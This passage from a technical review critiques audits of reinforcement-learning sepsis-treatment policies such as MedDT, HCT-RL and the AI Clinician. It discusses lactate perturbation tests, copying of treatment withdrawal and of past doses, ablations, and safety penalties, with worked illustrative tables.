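The MIMIC-IV test provides less independent evidence than Ren and Liao's term "external validation" suggests, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022), in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*, explain that the two databases also share admissions from 2008 to 2012. Some of the MIMIC-IV test patients may therefore have been in the policies' training data. Researchers can't remove these patients by matching patient IDs, because each database gives the same person a different ID.

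There are two ways around the overlap. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a field that places each patient's care in a three-year period, from 2008–2010 to 2020–2022. An auditor could use it to exclude anyone with an admission before 2014. Alternatively, developers could train the policies on the CareVue subset, which contains only MIMIC-III patients who are not in MIMIC-IV. But the subset has a higher death rate than the full database because its creators removed people who survived and later returned to the hospital. The first solution suits an audit better because it leaves the existing policies unchanged.

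Ren and Liao conclude that Toxic Mimicry is systematic and gets worse on new data, but they define it by the lactate test and report no MIMIC-IV result for that test. Their MIMIC-IV evidence comes from the creatinine and blood-pressure tests, which show other problems with MedDT. The evidence for the reversed response to lactate comes from one seed and one database.

### How far Ren and Liao take their results

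Ren and Liao acknowledge several of these limits. They say that they tested only two policy designs, that both databases reflect one academic hospital's practice and patients, and that variation across seeds in the lactate and blood-pressure tests needs further study. They add that guidelines may not capture every aspect of good care.

Ren and Liao also accept that the audit can't show whether patients would do better under a policy. They cite VASST, a trial that compared vasopressin with noradrenaline in septic shock. All its patients received vasopressors in line with blood-pressure targets, yet Ren and Liao note that individual outcomes still varied with the choice of drug. A policy could likewise respond in the right direction to every perturbation and still choose doses that are too high, too low or too late. They regard the audit as necessary but not sufficient, and would require a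 prospective clinical study of any policy that passes.

The claim that passing is necessary is too strong for the audit as Ren and Liao scored it. A policy that gives less fluid to patients with poor kidney function could fail the creatinine test for a defensible reason, as could one that fails the lactate test because it shifts treatment from fluids to vasopressor. Ren and Liao also read the 2021 sepsis guidelines as calling for higher doses as lactate rises, but the 2026 edition, as SCCM presents it, ties vasopressors to blood pressure instead. Passing should be a condition of use only for expectations graded as firm, such as the expected response to a fall in MAP from 65 to 50 mmHg.

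Ren and Liao think the same approach would work wherever guidelines indicate how a dose should change with the patient's condition. Their main example is mechanical ventilation in acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. A large randomised trial found that fewer patients died when the ventilator delivered small breaths of 6 mL per kilogram. A policy that exceeded this volume as oxygen levels worsened would fail the test. This test would be better founded than the lactate one, because the trial directly supports the limit and the policy controls only one quantity.

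### A fuller set of scores

A better scorecard starts with separate results for fluids and vasopressor, in the units doctors use. The auditor converts each dose back to those units with the scaling stored with the policy, then reports the average change in dose between two realistic levels of a variable, such as lactate at 2 and 8 mmol/L. The scorecard should also include a curve over all the levels to show any dip or recovery in between.

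The next score is the share of patients whose dose moves the wrong way. Qu and Färber similarly counted the checks in which predicted risk moved as expected. For a perturbation that should not lower the dose,

share reversed = (patients with Δ < −ε) / (patients whose original dose is above ε),

with Δ and ε as defined earlier. The denominator leaves out patients whose dose is already too low to fall by that much. If a policy recommends a vasopressor for 170 of 1,000 patients and cuts the dose for 85 of them, the share reversed is 8.5% of all patients but 50% of those who could lose any. When the expected response is a clear increase, patients who start with no vasopressor do count, because failing to start the drug is also an error.

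The auditor then repeats the count in clinically important groups, such as patients with a MAP below 65 mmHg or an age over 65. Ren and Liao point out that decisions about end-of-life care vary across racial, ethnic and socioeconomic groups, so errors learned from those decisions may affect some groups more than others. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 95% level, one is likely to look significant by chance, so the 2026 textbook recommends the Bonferroni correction, which would use a 99.75% interval for each comparison.

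Finally, the auditor should report an interval with each score. For a claim about one trained policy, the interval should reflect the choice of patients, so the auditor should resample whole patients rather than individual windows, because windows from the same stay are closely related. For a claim about a training method, the interval should also reflect variation across seeds.

The policy in the earlier example, which raised fluids from 2.0 to 2.4 and cut vasopressor from 1.0 to 0.5, shows what these scores add. Suppose one rescaled unit equals 150 mL of fluid per 4 hours or 0.10 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline, and all 1,000 test patients have a MAP near 65 mmHg and are receiving both treatments. With ten seeds, the scorecard for a rise in lactate from 2 to 8 mmol/L might look like this.

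| Score | Fluids | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Average original dose | 300 mL per 4 hours | 0.10 µg/kg/min |
| Average change | +60 mL | −0.05 µg/kg/min |
| 95% interval across seeds | +46 to +74 mL | −0.07 to −0.03 µg/kg/min |
| Share reversed | 10% | 70% |
| 95% interval across seeds | 8% to 12% | 61% to 79% |

This policy raises treatment by nearly 10% on the combined score and passes. But the separate scores show that it cuts vasopressor for most patients whose blood pressure is barely adequate, and that more training runs are unlikely to change this.

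## Tracing a wrong response to its cause

If a policy recommends less treatment as lactate rises, its developers need to know why before they can repair it. The policy may have learned from patients whose doctors were withdrawing treatment, or it may mostly repeat earlier doses. The audit may have given it contradictory information. Very high lactates may also be so rare in the training records that the policy's response to them is arbitrary. These causes can occur together, but they lead to different results in further tests, some of which can be run without retraining the policy.

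MedDT's treatment intensity fell by about 15% in Ren and Liao's lactate test. The intensity score combines fluids and vasopressor, so an auditor would first check which of them fell.

### Patients whose doctors withdrew treatment

Ren and Liao attribute the wrong response to end-of-life care in the training records. A patient dying of septic shock often has a very high lactate. If doctors and family agree to stop life-sustaining treatment, the vasopressor dose drops to zero while lactate is still high. The policy receives the lactate and the doses but not the reason for the change. If it is trained on enough such records, it may recommend low doses for a patient whom doctors are still trying to save. Ren and Liao call this toxic mimicry. They cite a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths involving withdrawal of treatment ranged from 0% to 84%, so the pattern could be strong in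 one hospital's records and absent from another's.

This is plausible, but Ren and Liao don't show that it happened in their data. They don't report how many such patients there were or how the doctors' doses varied with lactate.

The AI Clinician's team had decided in advance to exclude such patients, according to Komorowski in *Life Sciences Reporting Summary*. They inferred withdrawal when a patient had received a vasopressor, was off it when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. All exclusions together removed about 2,200 of some 19,300 eligible MIMIC-III admissions.

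Such a rule misses patients whose doctors limited treatment in other ways, for example by refusing to raise the dose further or by never starting the drug. The details of the code matter too. Microsoft's *mimic sepsis*, a corrected Python version of the AI Clinician's scripts, has two filters. One removes patients who died within 90 days if all of the following were true:

- their vasopressor dose had peaked above 0.3 µg/kg/min and was zero at the last step
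- their last SOFA score was at least half its peak
- their record had fewer than 20 steps.

The other filter removes patients who died within 48 hours of leaving intensive care if their record ended less than 24 hours before death or discharge. Neither filter would remove a patient whose dose peaked at 0.25 and who died three days after moving to a ward for comfort care.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), some of whom helped develop the AI Clinician, concede that some end-of-life patients with untreated low blood pressure remained in the data and distorted what the policy learned. They don't say how many, but another of their findings suggests that end-of-life care was not the main reason low blood pressure went untreated. Doctors were more likely to leave very low blood pressure untreated when lactate levels and SOFA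 scores were low, perhaps because those patients seemed fairly well otherwise. If withdrawal of treatment had been the main reason, untreated low blood pressure should have been more common in patients with high lactate.

It is unclear whether Ren and Liao kept the exclusion. They say only that their pipeline follows the AI Clinician's, and give no cohort size or list of exclusions. Huang, Yang and Rahmani (2025) also drew on the AI Clinician's methods in *MIMIC-Sepsis*, but changed this step to exclude patients who died shortly after admission to intensive care. That rule would miss a withdrawal on the fifth day. Toxic mimicry is a much stronger explanation if Ren and Liao dropped the exclusion, because otherwise the few withdrawals that remained would have to account for the whole effect.

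The exclusion can also create a bias, because it depends on whether the patient died. Suppose doctors stop the vasopressor in 100 patients, of whom 80 survive and 20 die within a day. Some of the 20 were receiving comfort care, and others died because the doctors stopped the drug too early. The rule removes all 20, so stopping appears perfectly safe. A policy that learns from outcomes could then stop the drug too readily.

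The direct test is to retrain the policy without comfort-care records. Ren and Liao write that the records have no goal-of-care labels, but the bedside charts in MIMIC-III include a code-status field, with entries such as "comfort measures only". Some patients have no entry, and doctors may hold back treatment for hours before anyone writes the order. It is therefore safer to end each record some hours before the order, for instance 12, which also keeps the patient's earlier, active treatment in the data.

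This also removes many of the highest lactates, so the test needs a control. The developers train another copy of the policy after removing the same number of steps from patients who were equally sick and had similar lactates but no comfort-care order. If withdrawal is the cause, the reversed response should shrink after the comfort-care cut but not after the control cut.

A quick first check is to plot the doctors' doses against lactate for patients with similar MAP. If the doses rise with lactate even when comfort-care patients are included, the policy had no obvious reversed pattern to copy.

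### Copying the previous dose

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain how a policy can learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Their illustration is a network that learns to drive by imitating a person. Its input includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road this fails, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake. The network has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause, an error known as causal confusion.

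De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs in simple control tasks and Atari games. Every policy had almost no error on held-out examples from the expert. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had the lower error but played worse. They also cite a driving study in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't. When driving, the network with past positions covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the name "copycat problem" for cases where the misleading input is the previous action.

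This kind of copying is easy with hospital records because vasopressor infusions often run for many hours. Huang and colleagues trained models to predict whether a patient would need a vasopressor in the next 24 hours. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who will need the drug above one who won't. Including treatment variables raised an LSTM's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.911. For an LSTM predicting death in hospital, these variables raised AUROC only from 0.825 to 0.838. Past treatment therefore helped much more in predicting what doctors would do next than in predicting whether the patient would survive. However, Huang and colleagues suggest that the mortality models' data may be too early to show the effects of treatment, since it came from the first six hours.

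Unlike a brake light, a previous dose is information that doctors need. A patient with a MAP of 65 mmHg on a high vasopressor dose is far sicker than one with the same pressure on no drug. A policy can reasonably use the dose history, as long as it doesn't override the patient's condition.

Copying the last dose also can't by itself explain MedDT's 15% fall in treatment. The audit leaves the recorded doses unchanged, so a policy that only repeats the last dose would recommend the same treatment at every lactate level. Copying could explain a weak response, such as MedDT's nearly identical vasopressor slopes in the blood-pressure test.

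*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) demonstrates a good way to detect whether a policy is copying its previous command. Lee trained a drone policy to imitate an expert. Its commands typically differed from the expert's by 0.02 metres per second, yet it failed all 60 simulated missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with the same input from another moment. Replacing the previous command changed the new one by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01, which showed that the policy was mostly repeating its previous command.

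An auditor can swap dose histories between patients in the same way. Suppose patient A has been on noradrenaline at 0.10 µg/kg/min and patient B on 0.30, and the policy recommends 0.11 for A. With B's dose history and A's other measurements, it recommends 0.29. That is a rise of 0.18, or 90% of the difference between the two histories. If swapping in B's measurements instead changes the recommendation by only 0.01, the policy is mainly copying past doses. Some dependence on past doses is appropriate, so clinicians should judge the same swapped cases for comparison.

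### COOL-MC: optimal survival and heavy reliance on the last dose

A policy can rely heavily on past treatment and still get a perfect score. Gross (2026) showed this in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, using ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark that other researchers built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients with the AI Clinician's data preparation. It has 716 states, nearly all of them patient clusters, and the same 25 treatment combinations. The policy receives the average values of 47 variables for the patient's cluster. After each treatment, the simulated patient moves to another state, with probabilities estimated from the records, until the patient survives or dies.

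COOL-MC combines methods for explaining neural networks with a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities in a system of this kind. Gross could therefore calculate the probability of survival under a policy instead of estimating it from past patients. It is 0.8751 under the best possible policy and 0.633 under the worst.

Gross trained a network to imitate the optimal policy the model checker had found, then refined it over 25,000 simulated episodes. During refinement, a safety mechanism replaced any suboptimal treatment with an optimal one. The finished policy matched the optimum of 0.8751. It recommended no treatment in 32.4% of states and maximum fluids without vasopressor in 20.4%. About 22% of simulated patients survived without receiving either treatment, and 10% received the maximum of both at some point.

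To find out what drove these choices, Gross disconnected one input at a time and recalculated survival. Survival fell most when the policy lost the fluid dose from the previous four hours. Gross also shuffled each input's values between states and measured how much the policy's choices changed. By this measure, the previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states, and every simulated patient passed through at least one of those states. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose with little regard for the patient's condition. This could fail in patients whose doses and condition are related differently than in the benchmark.

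The ranking supports a weaker claim than Gross's statement that the policy relies "almost entirely" on past dosing, because an input can rank first even if the other 46 together matter more. The optimal policy may itself follow the previous dose closely. If so, the network learned its target correctly and the pattern came from the benchmark. Comparing the optimal dose with the previous dose in each state would show whether the optimal policy does this.

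Auditors should check the timing of this variable in any policy that uses it. In the Microsoft scripts, it holds the fluid given in the same four-hour window as the vital signs. If developers pair those vital signs with the treatment from that window, the input already contains the dose that the policy is supposed to choose.

COOL-MC shows how to detect a policy's reliance on past doses, but Gross did not vary lactate alone, so the results don't show whether this policy would reduce treatment as lactate rises. The results also come from one policy in a benchmark that Gross says should not guide medical practice.

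### When the dose history contradicts the altered patient

The audit itself may cause part of the fall. Ren and Liao changed lactate at all six steps but left the recorded doses alone. Suppose a patient had a lactate of 2 mmol/L for a day and received noradrenaline at 0.05 µg/kg/min throughout. If the auditor raises every lactate value to 10, the record describes a patient whose lactate was dangerously high for a day while the doctors never increased a low dose. Real patients with such records are unusual. Their high lactate may have come from liver disease, or their doctors may have decided to limit treatment.

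Suppose the training data contain 100 such patients. The doctors stopped the drug in 60 of them and raised it to 0.10 in the other 40, so the average next dose was 0.04. MedDT is trained to minimise squared error, so its best prediction is the average. If similar patients with a lactate of 2 stayed on 0.05, MedDT will lower the dose from 0.05 to 0.04 as lactate rises. It could do this even if it raises the dose for high-lactate patients who have been receiving full treatment.

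HCT-RL receives no past doses, so this conflict can't affect it. The same lactate test is therefore harder for MedDT than for HCT-RL.

To check for a conflict, the auditor runs the fixed policy with each lactate level and each of two dose histories. The invented results below are recommended noradrenaline doses in µg/kg/min.

| Lactate at all six steps | Past doses of 0.05 | Past doses of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
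| 2 mmol/L | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 10 mmol/L | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Effect of lactate | −0.01 | +0.04 |

Here the policy lowers the dose only when the past doses are too low for the lactate, which suggests that the mismatch between the two causes the wrong response. If the dose fell in both columns, that would suggest a different cause. The auditor should compare results within a column, because if lactate and past doses are raised together, the policy could recommend a higher dose simply by copying the past doses.

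Another check is to change only the latest lactate value. The earlier doses remain plausible because the doctors would not yet have had time to respond to the new value. If the policy still cuts treatment, a conflict between the lactate values and the doses is not the main cause.

Even if the conflict explains the fall, the result still matters, because some real patients have a high lactate and too little treatment, and a policy that recommends even less for them is dangerous. The finding would then apply only to these undertreated patients, not to everyone with a high lactate.

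### Too few patients with very high lactate

Ren and Liao's sweep reaches about 13.7 mmol/L under the illustrative conversion used earlier. On the log-normal curve fitted earlier to first-day lactates in MIMIC-IV, about 17% of values exceed 4 mmol/L, 2% exceed 8 and 0.3% exceed 12. Patients who stay above 12 for six steps are rarer still. With so few examples, the policy's response at these levels may depend largely on chance in training.

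If a shortage of examples is the cause, policies trained with different seeds should agree at common lactate levels and diverge at high ones. The auditor can plot the response for each seed, then repeat the plot using only altered patients inside the data support. If the response falls for every seed and still falls inside the data support, a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the cause.

MedDT's treatment intensity fell as lactate rose, then partly recovered at the highest levels. Scarce data could explain the recovery, but it explains the fall less well, because the fall began at levels where patients are more common. Withdrawal of treatment could explain the fall, but it doesn't fit the recovery well, because its effect should be strongest at the highest levels, where more patients are dying. The pattern is only weak evidence for either explanation, since the published curve comes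 from one seed.

### Changing one thing at a time

Ren and Liao attribute the difference between their two policies mainly to MedDT's use of past doses. However, MedDT's return-to-go and HCT-RL's long-term value estimates could also affect the response to lactate. HCT-RL's training also penalises high value estimates for doses that doctors didn't give, and includes predicting the patient's next state.

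A less prominent difference is that the imitation part of HCT-RL's training gives steps with a dose above 0.01 a weight 21 times that of steps with little or no treatment. This greatly reduces the influence of records in which doctors stopped treatment, so HCT-RL might avoid toxic mimicry even if it did receive past doses.

HCT-RL's importance weights may increase the influence of treatment withdrawal, which Ren and Liao intend them to reduce. Each weight is roughly one divided by the probability of the doctor's action. Suppose that, among similar patients, doctors continue the vasopressor in 80% of cases and stop it in 20%. The weights are then 1.25 for continuing and 5 for stopping, so each withdrawal counts four times as much as each continuation.

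An ablation removes or changes one component, retrains the policy and repeats the audit. Testing every combination of seven components would require 128 versions of the policy, so starting with the two most likely causes is better. The table shows invented changes in MedDT's vasopressor dose as lactate rises from 2 to 8 mmol/L.

| Training records | Past doses included | Past doses withheld |
|---|---|---|
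| All records | −15% | +2% |
| Records cut before comfort care | +3% | +4% |

In this example, either change removes the reversed response, which suggests that the policy learned the pattern from comfort-care patients and used their dose histories to recognise it. If the dose still fell by 15% with past doses withheld, but rose once the comfort-care records were removed, withdrawal alone could explain the result. With ten seeds for each version, this experiment takes 40 training runs.

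Withholding past doses also removes any conflict between those doses and the altered lactate. The auditor should therefore run the test with two dose histories before retraining anything, because the ablation could otherwise make a flaw in the audit look like a flaw in the policy. The auditor could also add past doses to HCT-RL. If its response then reverses, the dose history matters even with HCT-RL's training method, but if the response stays the same, some other part of the design may be preventing the reversal.

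A policy can also come to rely on a substitute for the input that the auditor removes. When Lee withheld the drone's last command, the policy began to copy the drone's measured velocity. Randomly hiding inputs during training did not solve the problem either, although *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a similar method for driving that hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

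In sepsis data, the SOFA score is an obvious proxy for the vasopressor dose. Microsoft's scripts give 3 points for circulation at doses up to 0.1 µg/kg/min and 4 points above that. Cumulative fluid balance reveals past fluids. After withholding the doses, the auditor can train a simple model to predict the last dose from the remaining inputs. If it predicts well, those inputs still contain information about the dose, and the auditor should repeat the swap test on the ones that do.

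## Repairing a policy and testing it again

Once developers know why a policy responds wrongly, they can change its training data, inputs, reward or training method. They can also leave the policy as it is and block certain doses when a hospital uses it. Each repair can introduce a new fault, so the auditor needs to know which faults to check for afterwards.

| What changes | Example | Fault it suits | New fault to look for |
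|---|---|---|---|
| Data | End records before comfort care | Copying treatment withdrawal | Erratic doses for the sickest patients, because fewer remain in the data |
| Inputs | Withhold past doses | Repeating the last dose | Sudden changes in dose |
| Reward | Deduct points for a dangerous dose | A dose that is clearly wrong in a definable situation | Poor doses just outside the definition |
| Training method | Limit how often the policy may break a rule | Frequent rule-breaking | Wrong treatment of patients the rule doesn't fit |
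| Doses in use | Refuse to lower vasopressor when MAP is below 65 mmHg | Rare but dangerous recommendations | An abrupt change in dose at 65 |

### Penalising four hazards in the AI Clinician

In 2022, Festor and colleagues tested the AI Clinician for dangerous recommendations, retrained it and tested it again. They followed AMLAS, a method for building a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. If a later stage exposes a problem, the team returns to an earlier one.

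With clinicians' help, Festor and colleagues defined four scenarios in which a patient receives too much or too little of either treatment. Two use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. The table shows how often each situation occurred in 984,269 recorded time points from MIMIC-III, and how often clinicians then gave the unsafe treatment.

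| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe treatment | Time points | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Maximum vasopressor, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or less, CVP 5 mmHg or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| D | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid, above 240 mL per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

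Festor and colleagues give the clinicians' total as 21,489, or 2.2% of all time points. The rows add up to 22,489, and a misprint or overlap between scenarios could explain the difference. The original AI Clinician chose an unsafe treatment 20,079 times. It did better than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D over a range of blood-pressure thresholds, but the difference in C could be due to chance.

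Some of the clinicians' decisions may have been deliberate. Festor and colleagues give the example of a patient with bleeding around the brain, whose doctors may use vasopressors to keep blood pressure unusually high.

To repair the policy, the team subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision matched one of the scenarios, then retrained the policy on the new rewards. They chose 30 by trial and error. The retrained policy made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 5.7% fewer than the original and 12% fewer than the clinicians. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which may have corrected some cases of untreated low blood pressure.

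One reason for the small improvement may be that the AI Clinician gives the same treatment to everyone in a group of similar patients. Suppose 10% of the patients in a group have a MAP below 55. Withholding treatment from the group then incurs an average penalty of 0.10 × 30 = 3 points. If survival still adds 100 points and death subtracts 100, a 1.5-percentage-point increase in survival is enough to offset that penalty. The policy will keep withholding treatment if the survival benefit estimated from the records is larger than that. A finer grouping by blood pressure might therefore help more than a larger penalty.

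The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues describe this as a slight loss, but the two values are based on different rewards, because the retrained policy's reward includes a penalty for unsafe decisions. These make up 1.9% of its choices, so the penalty lowers its value by about 0.58 points per step, or 8 points over a stay of 14 steps. Most of the drop could therefore come from the penalty, with little change in expected survival. The values are also hard to believe, because on the original scale of −100 to +100, 99.5 would mean that almost no patients die, and the clinicians' value of 0 would mean that about half of theirs do.

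### What recorded and altered patients can each show

Festor and colleagues ran their tests on recorded patients, without altering any measurements. Such tests show how often a hazard arises in practice, allow a direct comparison with doctors, and avoid the question of whether the patients could exist. They can also find a dangerous dose that a test of direction would miss. For example, a policy that gives the maximum vasopressor dose at a MAP of 100 mmHg fails scenario B. If the auditor lowers this patient's MAP to 90 and the dose stays at its maximum, the policy passes a test of direction because the dose has not fallen.

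Altered patients can reveal a wrong response that the scenarios miss. Suppose a policy gives noradrenaline at 0.10 µg/kg/min when a patient's MAP is 60 and only 0.05 when it is 50. It passes scenario A, which counts a failure only if the patient gets no vasopressor. Lowering MAP in a copy of the patient shows that the policy reduces the dose when it should increase it. Altered patients are also useful when records are scarce, as in scenario C, which occurred at only 661 time points.

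Both methods depend on the thresholds or expected responses the auditor chooses. It makes sense to start with recorded patients, since tests on them are quick to run, and then alter the patients closest to each hazard. For example, a patient with a MAP of 58 needs only a small change to match scenario A.

### Stopping sudden changes in vasopressor dose

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) repaired a different fault, sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Noradrenaline, a vasopressor, acts within minutes, so a large cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a large increase can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm.

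The team trained a policy to choose among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min. They then counted how many of 2,160 test patients would have at least one single-step jump between the lowest and highest levels.

| | Clinicians | Original policy | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a maximum jump | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
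| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

Jia and colleagues made two changes. They added the change in vasopressor dose since the previous step to the policy's inputs, and they added a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

penalty = λ × max(|recommended dose − previous dose| − 0.75, 0),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The repair removed more than three-quarters of the maximum jumps, but also about three-quarters of the policy's estimated advantage over the clinicians.

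A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, just below the threshold of 0.75, so the penalty doesn't apply to it and the count of maximum jumps excludes it. Jia and colleagues also plotted each patient's largest change and found the repaired policy smoother overall, which is better evidence than the count alone.

It is also unclear which of the two changes, if either, produced the improvement. Training adjusts a network's parameters according to how tiny changes in them affect the loss. Here the recommended dose can take only five values, so a tiny change almost never alters it, and the penalty as written gives training almost no guidance. Unless the code differs from the formula, the improvement probably came from the new input or from ordinary variation between training runs. Retraining with each change separately, over several random seeds, would show which one helped.

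### How HCT-RL's training addresses withdrawal

Ren and Liao designed HCT-RL to avoid learning from treatment withdrawal, and it passed their lactate test. Its training combines several repairs that the paper does not test separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

#### Removing past doses

HCT-RL receives no dose history, a design Ren and Liao call Causal Action Shielding. It prevents the policy from copying the last dose directly, but it doesn't block any doses. Jia and colleagues did the opposite and gave their policy information about past doses. Without that information, a policy can't distinguish a small dose adjustment from a large jump. An auditor should therefore check HCT-RL for sudden dose changes, which none of Ren and Liao's three tests measure.

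A hospital could leave past doses out of the policy's inputs and use a separate rule to limit how much the dose can change per step. This limit should be stricter for decreases than for increases, because a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may need much more vasopressor within minutes.

#### Weighting by inverse propensity

The propensity of a dose is the probability that doctors would give it to a patient in a particular state. HCT-RL estimates this with a separate network and gives each recorded step the weight

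w = 1 / propensity, kept between 0.1 and 10,

then divides all weights by their average. Ren and Liao say this reduces the influence of frequent actions that reflect custom instead of physiology, including withdrawal of treatment.

The argument works only where withdrawal is frequent. Suppose doctors either stop or continue the vasopressor, and a share p of similar patients have it stopped. Without weights, those patients make up p of the total influence on training. With weights of 1/p for stopping and 1/(1 − p) for continuing, the two groups have equal influence:

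p × 1/p = (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 1.

The influence of stopping the drug falls from 80% to 50% if 80% of doctors stopped it, and rises from 20% to 50% if 20% did. If 5% did, it rises from 5% to 33%, and would rise further without the upper limit of 10 on the weight. With more than two doses to choose from, the break-even point is lower, such as 20% for five equally spaced levels treated as separate choices.

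Withdrawing treatment may be the usual choice for patients close to death, but it should be uncommon among the larger group with high lactate who are still receiving full treatment. For them, the weights would strengthen the pattern that Ren and Liao want to suppress. The auditor can check this by grouping patients with similar lactate and blood pressure and calculating the share in each group whose treatment doctors withdrew.

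Estimating the propensity adds another problem, because HCT-RL assumes that doses follow a bell curve in each state. If 80% of doctors give 0.30 µg/kg/min and 20% give nothing, the fitted curve has a mean of 0.24 and an SD of 0.12. The curve is about 6.5 times as high at 0.30 as at zero, so stopping gets about 6.5 times the weight of continuing, instead of the 4 times that the true probabilities imply. Ren and Liao acknowledge that they did not test the effect of errors in the propensity estimates or of other limits on the weights.

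The weights may also matter less than this calculation suggests. They affect only the critic, the part of HCT-RL that estimates the long-term value of each dose. Because each weight depends only on the patient's state and the dose, multiplying the errors by the weights would not change the best estimates if the critic could fit every combination of state and dose exactly and nothing else affected its estimates. In practice, the weights matter because reducing a network's error on some cases can increase its error on others.

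#### Conservative value estimates

The critic may greatly overestimate the value of a dose that doctors rarely gave, because few records contradict it. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) counters this by adding a penalty to the critic's loss:

penalty = log Σ exp Q(s, ã) − Q(s, a).

Here a is the dose the doctor gave, and the sum covers other sampled doses ã, including the one the policy recommends. Minimising the penalty lowers the estimated values of the sampled doses and raises that of the doctor's dose.

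CQL therefore discourages unusual doses, but stopping a vasopressor is not unusual among patients who are dying. If most doctors stopped it, CQL raises the estimated value of stopping relative to other doses. The two repairs also partly conflict, because a rare dose gets a high weight, which makes the critic fit its recorded outcomes more closely and reduces the effect of the conservative penalty on it.

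The part of the training that most directly counters withdrawal is probably the 21-fold imitation weight on steps with active treatment. Suppose 90 patients receive no vasopressor and 10 similar patients receive 0.10, in the policy's units. If the extra weight applies to each drug separately, the best imitation of these 100 patients rises from 0.01 to

(10 × 21 × 0.10) / (90 + 10 × 21) = 0.07.

This happens whatever the reason for the zeros. If the 90 patients had recovered and no longer needed the drug, the same weight would encourage overtreatment. An audit of HCT-RL should therefore include recovering patients with normal MAP and lactate, for whom the expected vasopressor dose is close to zero.

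### Adding safety rules to training

Recent work often gives the policy a second score, a safety cost, alongside the reward. Training then looks for the highest reward that keeps the average cost below a limit. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) does this for sepsis by counting violations of guideline-based rules, such as giving high-dose vasopressors before enough fluid. Its training loss includes the term

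λ × (average violations − 0.10),

which penalises the policy more heavily as violations increase. The table shows the results for two versions of the patient's data, one with structured measurements only and one that also includes clinical notes and information about when staff took measurements.

| Policy | Violations before | Violations after | Estimated value before | Estimated value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
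| Structured measurements | 18.2% | 7.8% | 0.591 | 0.582 |
| Richer data | 13.1% | 5.3% | 0.679 | 0.662 |

The clinicians broke the rules 7.9% of the time, and their treatment had an estimated value of 0.528. The reduction in violations is large and comes with only a small loss of estimated value, but the same rules were used to train the policy and to measure its success. The rules may not suit every patient, since the 2026 sepsis guideline allows fluids and vasopressors to start together in unstable shock. A limit on the average violation rate also lets a policy break a rule often in a small group of patients if it rarely does so elsewhere.

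Some safety costs depend on the patient's condition rather than the dose. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a lactate above 4.0 mmol/L, an oxygen saturation below 88% and excessive vasopressor doses as violations. The lactate limit encourages a policy to choose treatments that seem to lower lactate. But a patient with cirrhosis may have a high lactate that neither fluids nor vasopressors can correct, and the cost could then push the policy towards overtreatment.

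*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) also sets a lactate constraint and penalises vasopressor use in the reward. A policy could reduce that penalty by undertreating patients in shock. The paper's "Appropriate Intensification Rate" can help detect this because it measures whether treatment increases as patients deteriorate. This measure is close to an audit's test of direction.

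In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that CQL controls unusual doses but not unusual patient states, so a series of ordinary doses can still lead to a state that the records barely cover. Their method trains a classifier to recognise combinations of state and dose that are well represented in the data, then limits how often the policy may go outside these combinations. A separate constraint covers medical safety limits.

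The separate constraint is essential for repairing the fault in this audit because treatment withdrawal appears often in many hospitals' records, so a policy that copies it can stay within the data and still be wrong. Yan and colleagues estimate that their method reduces mortality by 78% compared with clinicians, an effect too large to accept from past records alone.

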